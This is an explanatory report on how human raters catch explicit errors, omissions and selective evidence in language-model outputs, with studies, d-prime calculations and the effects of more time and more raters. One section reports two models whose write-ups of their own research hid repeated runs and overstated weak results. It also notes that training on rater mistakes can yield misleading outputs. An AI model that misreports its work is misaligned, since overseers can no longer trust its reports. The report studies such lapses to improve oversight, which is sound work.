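# Helping human raters detect omissions and errors in language-model outputs

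## Errors, omissions and selective evidence in model outputs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write summaries, reports and answers. Raters are people whom an organisation pays or asks to judge the quality or correctness of these outputs. Developers use raters' judgements to train models, developers and outside researchers use them to test models, and hospitals and companies use them to spot-check a tool before adopting it. Raters overlook false statements, missing caveats and one-sided selections of evidence. Researchers have measured several aids that might help: more time, more raters, rater training, displayed evidence, AI-written critiques (comments that point out flaws in an output), item-by-item checks and opposing arguments.

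### Who the raters are and what their ratings do

Many raters are contract workers. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms to choose preferred outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents one such pool, made up of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The vendor set their pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and level of education. Specialists cost more. Platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models, and recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

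Developers often disclose little about how they choose and prepare raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, found no information on rater screening or training in Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models, beyond a general assurance about best practices. This gap matters if working conditions affect ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that these conditions shift what raters notice, tolerate and reward, and that raters working under the same conditions may make the same mistakes.

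*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use of ratings in training. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters pick. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

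*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data. Training on such choices can produce outputs that mislead raters, so a rater's mistake can affect far more than the answer being rated.

In evaluation, a rating goes into a published result or a release decision, and the raters are often experts. For the same system card, specialists in chemical and biological defence used fixed scales to score how much the model could help with weapons development. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, judged models on its own everyday tasks by the standards it applies to its staff. In the July 2026 paper *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the raters had already worked on the research questions themselves, in two unpublished papers. They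 judged AI agents' attempts at the same questions and rejected both attempts.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a small spot check at UC San Diego Health. Before the hospital system deployed a tool that summarises patients' notes, ten physicians tried it out. They could open the underlying notes, and they left written comments on 147 summaries.

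### Three kinds of flaw

A doctor who is deciding whether to prescribe a drug might ask a model to summarize a review of five trials. Two of the trials found that the drug worked and three found that it did not. The review also includes a warning that the drug can damage the liver. Three possible outputs follow.

Output A covers all five trials and the liver warning, but it gives the share of patients who improved in one trial as 60% instead of the review's 40%. This is an explicit error, a statement in the output that is false or unsupported.

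Output B reports all five trials correctly but leaves out the liver warning. This is an omission, which means the output lacks something the reader needs. The missing information can be a caveat, as in this case, or a condition or finding.

Output C keeps the liver warning and accurately reports the two favourable trials, but omits the other three. This is selective evidence, meaning true evidence chosen so that the whole gives a false impression. The doctor concludes that every trial was favourable.

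Every sentence in B and C is true. C also has omissions, since three trials are missing, but it misleads the doctor because the missing trials all point the same way. If the model had left out one favourable and one unfavourable trial instead, the doctor would know less but would still have roughly the right picture.

None of these definitions mentions intent. *AVCORP* (2026), a study of deception, classifies tactics by motive, including cherry-picking and "strategic omission" (a true account whose gaps are designed to lead to a false conclusion). Raters have the text but seldom any evidence of motive, so the definition in *RCMN* (2026), a taxonomy of misleading public discourse, is easier to apply. Under that definition, a message is misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its individual statements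 are true.

These categories can overlap. Suppose the two favourable trials enrolled only adults under 60, and a summary contains the sentence "the drug works". One rater might record a missing condition and another an unsupported claim, and both could justify their choice. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied how dropped details lead to overbroad conclusions. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, and most of the models generalised more broadly than the researchers had, even when instructed to be accurate. Developers have since replaced those models, but anyone who counts flaws must still decide how to classify such cases.

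Omissions appear to be more common than errors in medical summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or errors. One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the summarised notes. Another found a summary that listed the narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiology note listed it as "severe". The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only a few notes at a time, which probably increased the number of omissions. The counts include only the problems that physicians noticed.

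A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has the same weakness. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had it summarise 25 hospital stays and used a detector to pick out up to ten suspected omissions in each summary. Each summary had an average of 5.6 omissions that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as clinically meaningful.

### What catching each flaw takes

A rater can catch the error in output A by comparing each sentence with the matching passage in the review. The work may be tedious, and some claims take expertise to check, but the rater only has to check the claims in the output and can stop after the last sentence.

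Output B gives no such list. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) argues that a missing fact is harder to detect than a false claim because it leaves no passage to inspect. The rater has to start from the source. A rater who has not read the review cannot know that it contains a liver warning, so B will look complete.

Lin and colleagues split the task of finding omissions into two judgements. For each sentence in the source, someone must decide whether it is salient, meaning that its content belongs in the summary, and whether it is covered, meaning that its content appears there. An omission is a sentence that is salient but not covered. The number of judgements grows with the length of the source. In their data, the records of 5,000 hospital stays contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay.

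Coverage is the more mechanical judgement of the two, but some cases are unclear. For example, if output B advised "regular blood tests" without mentioning the liver, it might or might not count as covering the warning. For this reason, Lin and colleagues use a three-point scale, with a middle grade for source sentences that support a claim in the summary but add a value, time or method that the summary lacks.

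Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to automate only the coverage judgement, which is whether a summary includes a given fact. Their method replaces that fact in the source with a plausible alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", and measures how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes according to a language model. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and hardly change if it omits it. They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries that differed in one fact. Given a randomly drawn summary with the fact and another without it, the score ranked them correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler version of the score, after a correction for the effect of rewording, was right only 59% to 62% of the time. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better.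 But the experiment did not test the harder half of the problem, deciding which facts matter, because the researchers had already chosen the fact.

For output C, the rater instead needs to see all five trials and then judge what a balanced account of them would look like. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) offers a simple measure of one part of this, which is the share of the favourable facts that an output includes minus the share of the unfavourable ones. Output C scores 2/2 − 0/3 = 1, the most lopsided score possible. An output that covers all five trials scores 0, and one that covers one trial from each side scores 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17.

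To judge whether a summary is selective, a rater must be able to weigh the trials as well as list them. A summary of five trials that focuses on the two favourable ones could be fair if those two enrolled 10,000 patients and the other three enrolled 60 between them.

An output can also include every relevant fact and still be slanted. Giannouris and colleagues gave 12 model configurations six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and compared neutral summaries with summaries written under an institutional aim, such as encouraging people to buy a financial product. The aim hardly changed which facts appeared, and the models still included about 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But favourable facts tended to move earlier, and the wording leaned towards the institution's aim in all 12 configurations. A rater who only checked whether each fact was present would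 have missed this. However, the models had little reason to omit anything, because each fact was a single sentence of about ten words. A model summarising a long review has to leave most of it out, so its selection of facts has far more scope to mislead.

### When a gap counts as an omission

Every summary leaves things out, and most of what it leaves out is no loss. In the hospital data of Lin and colleagues, clinicians' summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9% of the sentences in the patients' notes, and 63.5% of the sentences had no bearing on the summary. Including more also has a drawback. Kahl and colleagues recorded 17 complaints about irrelevant information, including one about a summary that listed bunions and chicken pox when the physician's concern was a colonoscopy.

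Whether a gap counts as an omission depends on the purpose and the reader. Giannouris and colleagues call a fact material if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. The liver warning is therefore material to a doctor about to prescribe the drug, especially if the patient already has liver disease. The same gap in output B is harmless to a statistician who only wants to know how the five trials assigned patients to groups. Kahl and colleagues suggest that some information was missing in their study because the tool used one fixed prompt for everyone, while emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart.

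Other researchers fix the purpose in advance. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, defines an omission as missing clinical information that was in the reference text, was important, and was needed for safe and effective care. Lin and colleagues instead rely on past practice, defining salience as the probability that a clinician would have included the content. Data on past practice are easy to collect in bulk, but they also reflect old habits, so a fact that clinicians routinely leave out will get a low score however much it matters to a particular patient.

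Rating instructions therefore have to name the reader and the decision. Otherwise, two careful raters can disagree about output B without either making a mistake.

### A misleading research report

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which models' reports on their own work misled by omission. In an experiment whose results Epoch AI published in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

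The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups explained at length how their methods worked, although the mechanisms they described had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier research they drew on. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, not new, or both. They could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

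Failing to mention the reruns is a material omission, because a reader who wants to know whether a method works needs to know how many attempts produced the best score. Reporting the lucky runs as the result is selective evidence. The implied claim that the method improves performance comes close to an explicit error, but a rater who had only the write-up could not have found it, because the write-up left out the information that undercuts the claim. The Epoch researchers had the transcripts and knew the earlier literature, but they still had to check each result themselves.

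## Measuring what raters miss

Raters and their employers seldom have a record like the transcripts that the Epoch researchers used, so nobody knows how many flaws the raters missed. One way to find out is to put known flaws into outputs and count how many the raters catch. Running this test without an aid gives a baseline, and running it again with one shows whether the aid helps.

### Building a test with known answers

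The test starts with real outputs, drawn at random from the kind of work the raters will judge. An expert checks each output against its source and repairs any mistakes, then makes a copy with one planted flaw. For the summary of five drug trials, one copy could give the wrong percentage, another could omit the liver warning and a third could omit the unfavourable trials. Each flawed copy is paired with the repaired output. Contractors have inserted bugs into code for the same purpose. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 such pairs from clinical notes.

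Skipping the repairs would make the false-alarm count unreliable, because a rater could correctly flag an error in an unrepaired note and have it counted as a false alarm. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, though they may have been too strict.

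A planted error has to be plausible, but raters must also be able to catch it. For *MEDEC*, a test of error detection in clinical notes, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had medical students put a wrong diagnosis, treatment or similar detail into 244 real hospital notes. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

Omissions are harder to plant because documents often state the same fact more than once. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they mapped in their repaired notes appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to completely remove a fact, only 71 passed a later check. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

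A summary that omits three trials to present selective evidence is shorter as well as one-sided, and raters might react to its length. A second control copy can separate the two effects by omitting one favourable and two unfavourable trials, which leaves one of each.

Raters should not know which outputs have planted flaws, or the number or kind of flaws. No rater should see both a flawed copy and its twin, because the difference between them would reveal the flaw. A random half of the raters can judge the flawed copy while the other half judge its twin.

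Raters should also name the flaw they found. On the hospital notes in Ben Abacha and colleagues' test, one doctor was right 76% of the time about whether a note contained an error. The figure fell to 42% when a correct answer also required picking the right sentence. So for about a third of the notes, the doctor correctly flagged an error but pointed to the wrong place.

The last step is to score each kind of flaw separately. Suppose a test has 80 explicit errors and 20 omissions, and raters catch 60% of the errors and 10% of the omissions. Their overall score is 50%, which hides how badly they did on omissions.

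### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Neither rate means much alone, since a rater who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a percentage p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. A rater who flags flawed and sound outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, while one who flags 84% of the flawed outputs and 16% of the sound ones has a d′ of about 2.

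The formula assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the rater, that flawed outputs arouse more on average, and that the rater flags anything above a personal threshold. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for flawed and sound outputs, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A rater who becomes warier lowers the threshold, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

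In an invented example, an aid raises the detection rate from 30% to 45%, while false alarms go from 10% to 20%.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 30% (z = −0.52) | 45% (z = −0.13) |
| False-alarm rate | 10% (z = −1.28) | 20% (z = −0.84) |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With the aid, raters find 50% more flaws, but d′ falls slightly because they also raise more false alarms. They have become more willing to flag flaws without getting better at recognizing them. At 45% detection, false alarms would have to stay below about 19% for the aid to count as a real improvement. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, d′ would have risen to 1.16.

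An organisation might still want raters to be more suspicious. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are flawed, the aid leads raters to find 15 more flawed outputs and to flag 90 more sound ones, or six extra false alarms for each extra flaw found. That could be worthwhile for drug doses, though not for film reviews. But the organisation could get much the same result by telling raters to be stricter, without paying for an aid.

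Small tests are too imprecise to settle such comparisons. With 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, each judged once, the 95% margin of error on a d′ of 0.76 is about ±0.4. The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged outputs and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

Ben Abacha and colleagues' results include a real case of high detection with many false alarms. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, flagged 452 of the 475 notes with planted errors, or 95%. Its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 278 of the 450 sound notes, or 62%. Its d′ was therefore about 1.4, which means it separated flawed notes from sound ones much less well than the 95% detection rate alone suggests.

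### What people miss without help

Biro and colleagues tested physicians on AI-drafted replies to patients in a 2025 study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the participants were 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulation, each physician saw 18 patient messages with drafted replies and could edit the drafts before "sending" them.

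Four of the 18 drafts were flawed. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the flaws as a typo in a drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that gave only general information about stomach viruses when a child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

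In epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each flaw, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, yet 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

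Fox and colleagues read these results as showing that physicians catch omissions about as often as objective errors, but four drafts are thin evidence for that. The omissions were also fairly easy to check, because the patient's message was short and on the screen, so a physician who knew the signs of ketoacidosis did not have to search a long record for them. Nobody can calculate d′ without a matching figure for needless changes to the 14 sound drafts.

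People seem to do better when told to look for omissions, though they also raise many false alarms. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, read AI-written medical summaries next to their sources, highlight important content that was missing and edit the summaries. In the 38 reviews without AI help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average. Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the average depends heavily on who took part.

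Those clinicians highlighted about 33 source sentences per review, and only 15.2% of them were omissions according to the answer key. The rest were not necessarily mistakes, because OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the key guided by a single human-written summary of each source, and a clinician could reasonably want more in a summary than its writer included. Each review took 11.4 minutes, including editing, which is a lot of expert time for finding half the omissions.

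In Ben Abacha and colleagues' test, all of the planted flaws were explicit errors, and about half of the notes had one. Two doctors, who between them read 569 of the notes, correctly judged whether a note contained an error 80% and 72% of the time. Fox and colleagues cite figures of 81% and 69%, which cover only the notes adapted from medical exam questions. The doctors' scores measure accuracy across both sound and flawed notes, and flagging every note would have scored about 51%. If the doctors' notes had the same mix of errors as the full test, the doctors caught roughly 81% and 71% of the errors and flagged 22% and 28% of the sound notes. Their d′ would then be about 1.7 and 1.1, compared with 1.4 for o1-preview.

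Radiologists score even higher on some tests. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. The review also cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of omissions, with a mean of 61.8%.

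Those omissions, however, were missing words, which a reader could notice from the report alone because a sentence that lacks a word often looks broken. A summary that leaves out a liver warning still looks complete. Experience also seems to matter. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, which also compared a model with 12 radiologists and may describe the same experiment, two groups of residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors. Senior and attending radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%.

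None of these experiments measured selective evidence as a separate kind of flaw, so we cannot tell from them how often raters would miss the problem with the summary that reports only the two favourable trials.

### Audits of AI-written clinical notes

A baseline test shows how well raters find flaws. To work out how many flaws they miss in practice, an organisation also needs to know how common each kind of flaw is. These rates are best studied for AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the record.

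Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with checked transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies (such as one week instead of one year) 8.3%, and hallucinations (content with no basis in the recording) 7.8%. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six, depending on the product.

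Most of the omissions were minor. Four doctors rated the severity of each error on a five-grade scale, and 5.3% of omissions reached the top two grades, compared with 17.6% of inaccuracies and 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so numerous that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors. A rating process that checked only for false statements would have missed most of the serious errors in these notes.

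Other audits differ on the share of errors that are omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected several of them in *One note in three*. Biro and colleagues found that omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of another's. The share was 76.3% in an audit of five products and 86.3% in a test of ChatGPT-4. Fox and colleagues found a share of only 23.1% in their own audit of 565 notes from three products.

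Much of this spread could come from how auditors count. Draper and colleagues counted any clinical detail from the consultation that was missing from the note. Fox and colleagues had one AI model propose errors, then told that model and a second one to check them and reject any they defensibly could. The models could reject an omission, for example, because leaving out the detail was normal practice in medical notes, because it was immaterial, or because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This standard removes many small omissions, but it is hard to justify dismissing an invented physical examination.

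To measure how the standard for confirming an error affects the results, Fox and colleagues had the same model check 1,295 suspected errors twice, changing only the instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

The strict count probably leaves out real problems. A physician co-author reviewed 21 confirmed errors and nine rejected ones without knowing which were which, and judged 20 of the confirmed errors and all nine rejected ones to be genuine failures. The nine do not represent all rejections, because they were drawn from those the checking models had rated as important.

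Human auditors also disagree, even about the same summary. In Lin and colleagues' study of hospital summaries, at least one of the two clinicians confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.8. Requiring one clinician's agreement instead of two would therefore double the number of omissions counted.

The share of errors that are omissions can fall because omissions become rarer or because other errors become more common. The percentage of notes with an omission avoids this problem and agrees better across studies. Physicians in one pilot reported accidental omissions in 18% of their AI-drafted notes, and Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of theirs. The agreement may be partly luck, since the products and the auditors' standards differed.

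### Planted flaws and natural flaws

A planted flaw is usually a single, clean change to an otherwise sound output. Natural flaws come in groups and are often partial. A summary might leave out the liver warning in one place, hint at it in another, and have three other gaps. Raters could find such an output easier to flag, because it has more flaws to notice, or harder to diagnose, because the hint makes the warning seem covered.

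Fox and colleagues tested two AI checkers on both kinds of flaw. When the omissions were planted, the first checker detected 24.6% of the flawed notes and flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. On real notes from commercial scribes, with the same rule for flagging, it detected 51.7% of the flawed notes and flagged 22.4% of the sound ones. Its detection rate doubled, but its d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.8. The second checker's detection rate rose from 36.9% to 85.1% and its false-alarm rate from 6.2% to 44.2%, so its d′ stayed at about 1.2.

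This is partly because the "sound" real notes were only those in which an earlier audit had not confirmed any error, so some of the false alarms may have been correct. Human raters might also react differently from AI checkers. But an organisation that tested its raters only on planted flaws could badly misjudge how many outputs they will flag in practice.

Collecting natural flaws is an alternative to planting them. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,480 radiology reports whose revision records contained real errors, to test AI proofreading. These errors are realistic, but revision records leave out the flaws that everyone missed, which matter most for measuring raters.

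The test can also change how raters behave, since people who expect flaws probably look harder. The human results fit this pattern. Physicians handling patient messages caught 25% to 35% of the flaws, clinicians who were looking for omissions caught about half, and doctors who had to decide whether each note contained an error caught roughly 70% to 80%. But the documents and flaws also differed, so these results can't show how much of the difference came from expectation.

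Raters who trust an AI can miss its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was advice from a new AI product. The advice was correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians in their own study had also become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

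The share of flawed outputs in a test should therefore be close to the share in real work. In Biro and colleagues' study, 22% of outputs were flawed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of AI replies to cancer patients in which about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If real flaws are rarer than planted ones, physicians may be even less alert at work than they were in the simulation. But clinicians in two of the live deployments in the review used only 12% and 20% of the drafts, which means many flawed drafts would never reach a patient.

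A test with a realistic share of flawed outputs has to be large. At 7%, raters would have to judge more than 1,400 outputs for the test to include 100 flawed ones. Mixing a few planted flaws into the raters' normal work over several months spreads out the work and makes the test harder to notice, but someone has to remove the flaws before anyone relies on the outputs. If that is impractical, a shorter test with a higher share of flawed outputs can still compare raters with and without an aid, if both groups see the same mix. Raters will probably detect a higher share of flaws in the shorter test than in everyday work.

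## More time, more raters and training

An organisation can help its raters without AI by giving them more time, having several of them judge each output, or training them. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from related tasks such as reading comprehension, translation and journal peer review, and most of it has no separate count of omissions.

### More time

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) compared hurried and unhurried readers while building *QuALITY*, a reading test for language models. The test has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging roughly 3,900 words. Hurried readers saw a question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose. Unhurried readers had no time limit and were told to read the whole text first.

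The hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time and the unhurried ones 91.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 4% of an average text in 40 seconds.

Extra time would probably help less with ordinary questions, because the question writers earned a bonus for each clear question that most hurried readers got wrong. The 91.2% accuracy is also slightly inflated, because the readers' own votes helped set the answer key.

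However, these readers knew what to look for and could search the text for words from the question. A rater with the summary of five drug trials could likewise search the review for "liver", but only if they already suspected that it contained a liver warning.

An organisation controls how much time it allows raters, but many studies record only how much time people use, which is harder to interpret. People may slow down on hard items, which they are also more likely to get wrong, and this can hide a benefit of extra time. Conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate, which can make extra time look more helpful than it is.

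*Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, reports that people correctly judged whether content was true 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% of the time when they were quicker. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested annotations of tables. The time they spent had no overall correlation with their accuracy, but in a statistical model that included other factors, people who spent longer were more accurate and left fewer of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

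*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time participants were allowed. Those with sufficient time judged relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than those with little time, but neither group was rating outputs for omissions. Participants in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) had a more similar task, finding errors in a model's answers. That experiment varied the length of the answers but not the reading time, so it could not separate the effects of the two.

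Translation research has some of the best recent figures on slow and fast rating. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of people who marked errors in English-to-Russian translations, usually a paragraph at a time. The first group had worked for an annual translation competition. The second had to prove their English proficiency but needed no translation experience, and the third were professional translators.

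| Raters | Median time per paragraph | Errors marked per paragraph | Major errors marked per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Raters with tested English | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The professionals spent almost four minutes longer on each paragraph than the second group, but nearly all of the additional errors they marked were minor. We cannot determine the effect of time alone from these results, because the groups also differed in skill and training, and the professionals followed a different procedure. The totals also combine omissions with mistranslations, grammar mistakes and other errors.

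More marks can also mean more false alarms. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists marked errors in a new set of translations, and their marks served as the reference for judging other raters. Competition raters found 12.3% of the errors in the reference, raters without formal translation training found 31.8%, and another professional found 46.8%. The share of marks that matched nothing in the reference also rose, at 38%, 54% and 56% respectively. Some of these may have been real errors that the reference missed, since even professionals found less than half of the errors that other professionals marked.

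A better test of extra time is to have the same person check the same output again. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in news translations and later review marks, sometimes their own. When reviewing their own work, raters removed about 10% of their marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese-to-English translations and 41% for English-to-German. The new marks were probably mostly right, because reviewed marks agreed better with other raters' marks. So even experienced raters miss many errors the first time, although this experiment did not count omissions separately either.

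Extra time helps raters find omissions only if they spend it on the source, since rereading the summary will not show what is missing. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) describes a translation project that had annotators mark omissions in the source, at the words the translation had dropped, which directed their attention there.

Reading the source can take much longer than reading the output. The hospital records in Lin and colleagues' study averaged about 580 sentences. At 15 words per sentence and 240 words a minute, a rater would need about 36 minutes to read one. Doubling a five-minute limit would let the rater read just over a quarter of the record, and a fact the output omits could easily be in the rest.

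No experiment appears to have varied the time limit while keeping the outputs the same and counting omissions separately, so it is not known how many more omissions raters would find with twice the time. Raters can still miss other flaws when the limit is generous. Contractors reviewing code missed bugs despite spending a median of 50 minutes, and raters judging outputs optimised to persuade were misled even though they used their full three minutes.

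### More raters

Suppose each rater catches 30% of flawed outputs and flags 10% of sound ones. If three raters judge every output and one flag is enough to mark it as flawed, they miss a flawed output only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%, so together they catch 66%.

Under a majority rule, at least two of the three raters have to flag the output. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18.9%, and the chance that all three do is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. The detection rate is therefore about 22%, lower than the 30% for a single rater. The same calculations give the false-alarm rates.

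| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Any flag from three raters | 66% | 27% | 1.01 |
| Majority of three raters | 22% | 3% | 1.13 |

Both rules raise d′ because three raters supply more information than one. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are flawed, the any-flag rule finds 36 more of them than a single rater and adds 154 false alarms, or about four for each extra flaw. The majority rule finds eight fewer flaws than a single rater and produces 65 fewer false alarms. An organisation that is worried about missing flaws should count any flag and have someone check the flagged outputs. Checking a flag is easier than finding a flaw if the rater has named the missing fact.

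A majority vote raises the detection rate only when each rater catches more than half of the flaws. Three raters who each catch 70% would catch 78% by majority vote. The physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients caught only 25% to 35% of flaws, so a majority vote among them would probably have lowered their detection rate.

Yes-or-no votes also don't record how suspicious each rater was. If the raters instead scored their suspicion and the organisation averaged the scores, d′ would rise to 0.76 × √3, or about 1.31, under the assumptions behind d′. At a 10% false-alarm rate, they would then catch about 51% of the flawed outputs.

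All of these figures assume that raters make mistakes independently, but some flaws are harder for everyone to catch. If each rater catches 55% of conspicuous omissions and 5% of obscure ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the average is still 30%. With three raters and the any-flag rule, the detection rate is then 91% for the conspicuous omissions and 14% for the obscure ones. The overall rate is 53%, compared with 66% if mistakes were independent.

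In the extreme case, all the raters read only the summary and nobody notices that a fact is missing. Adding a hundred more raters who also skip the source would not help.

Adding more hurried readers also helped little in the reading test. At least three of the five hurried readers chose the right answer for only 50.1% of the questions, compared with an average of 48.2% for one hurried reader. Together, the five spent nearly six minutes on each question, including the time to read it. An unhurried reader spent about 2.5 to 3 minutes per question and was right 91.2% of the time. The unhurried readers' time per question was low partly because they answered 20 questions after reading each text once, but a rater who reads a source carefully can also use that reading to check several outputs.

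Missing details can also get past several experts. In *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?*, Schroter, Glasziou and Heneghan examined 51 reports of clinical trials published in 2006 in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reports were written by people, peer reviewed and edited. Even so, 57% of them didn't describe the treatment fully enough for another doctor to repeat it. Reviewers and editors had missed most of the problems, although about two thirds of those they noticed were fixed before publication.

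An organisation can try to make its raters less likely to make the same mistakes. It could assign each rater a different part of the source to read closely, and count a flag from any one of them. The raters would then cover more of the source in the same time, but only one person would have a good chance of noticing each missing fact. It could also hire raters with different expertise, since a liver specialist and a statistician would probably notice different gaps in the drug summary. These ideas follow from the arithmetic but still need testing on omissions.

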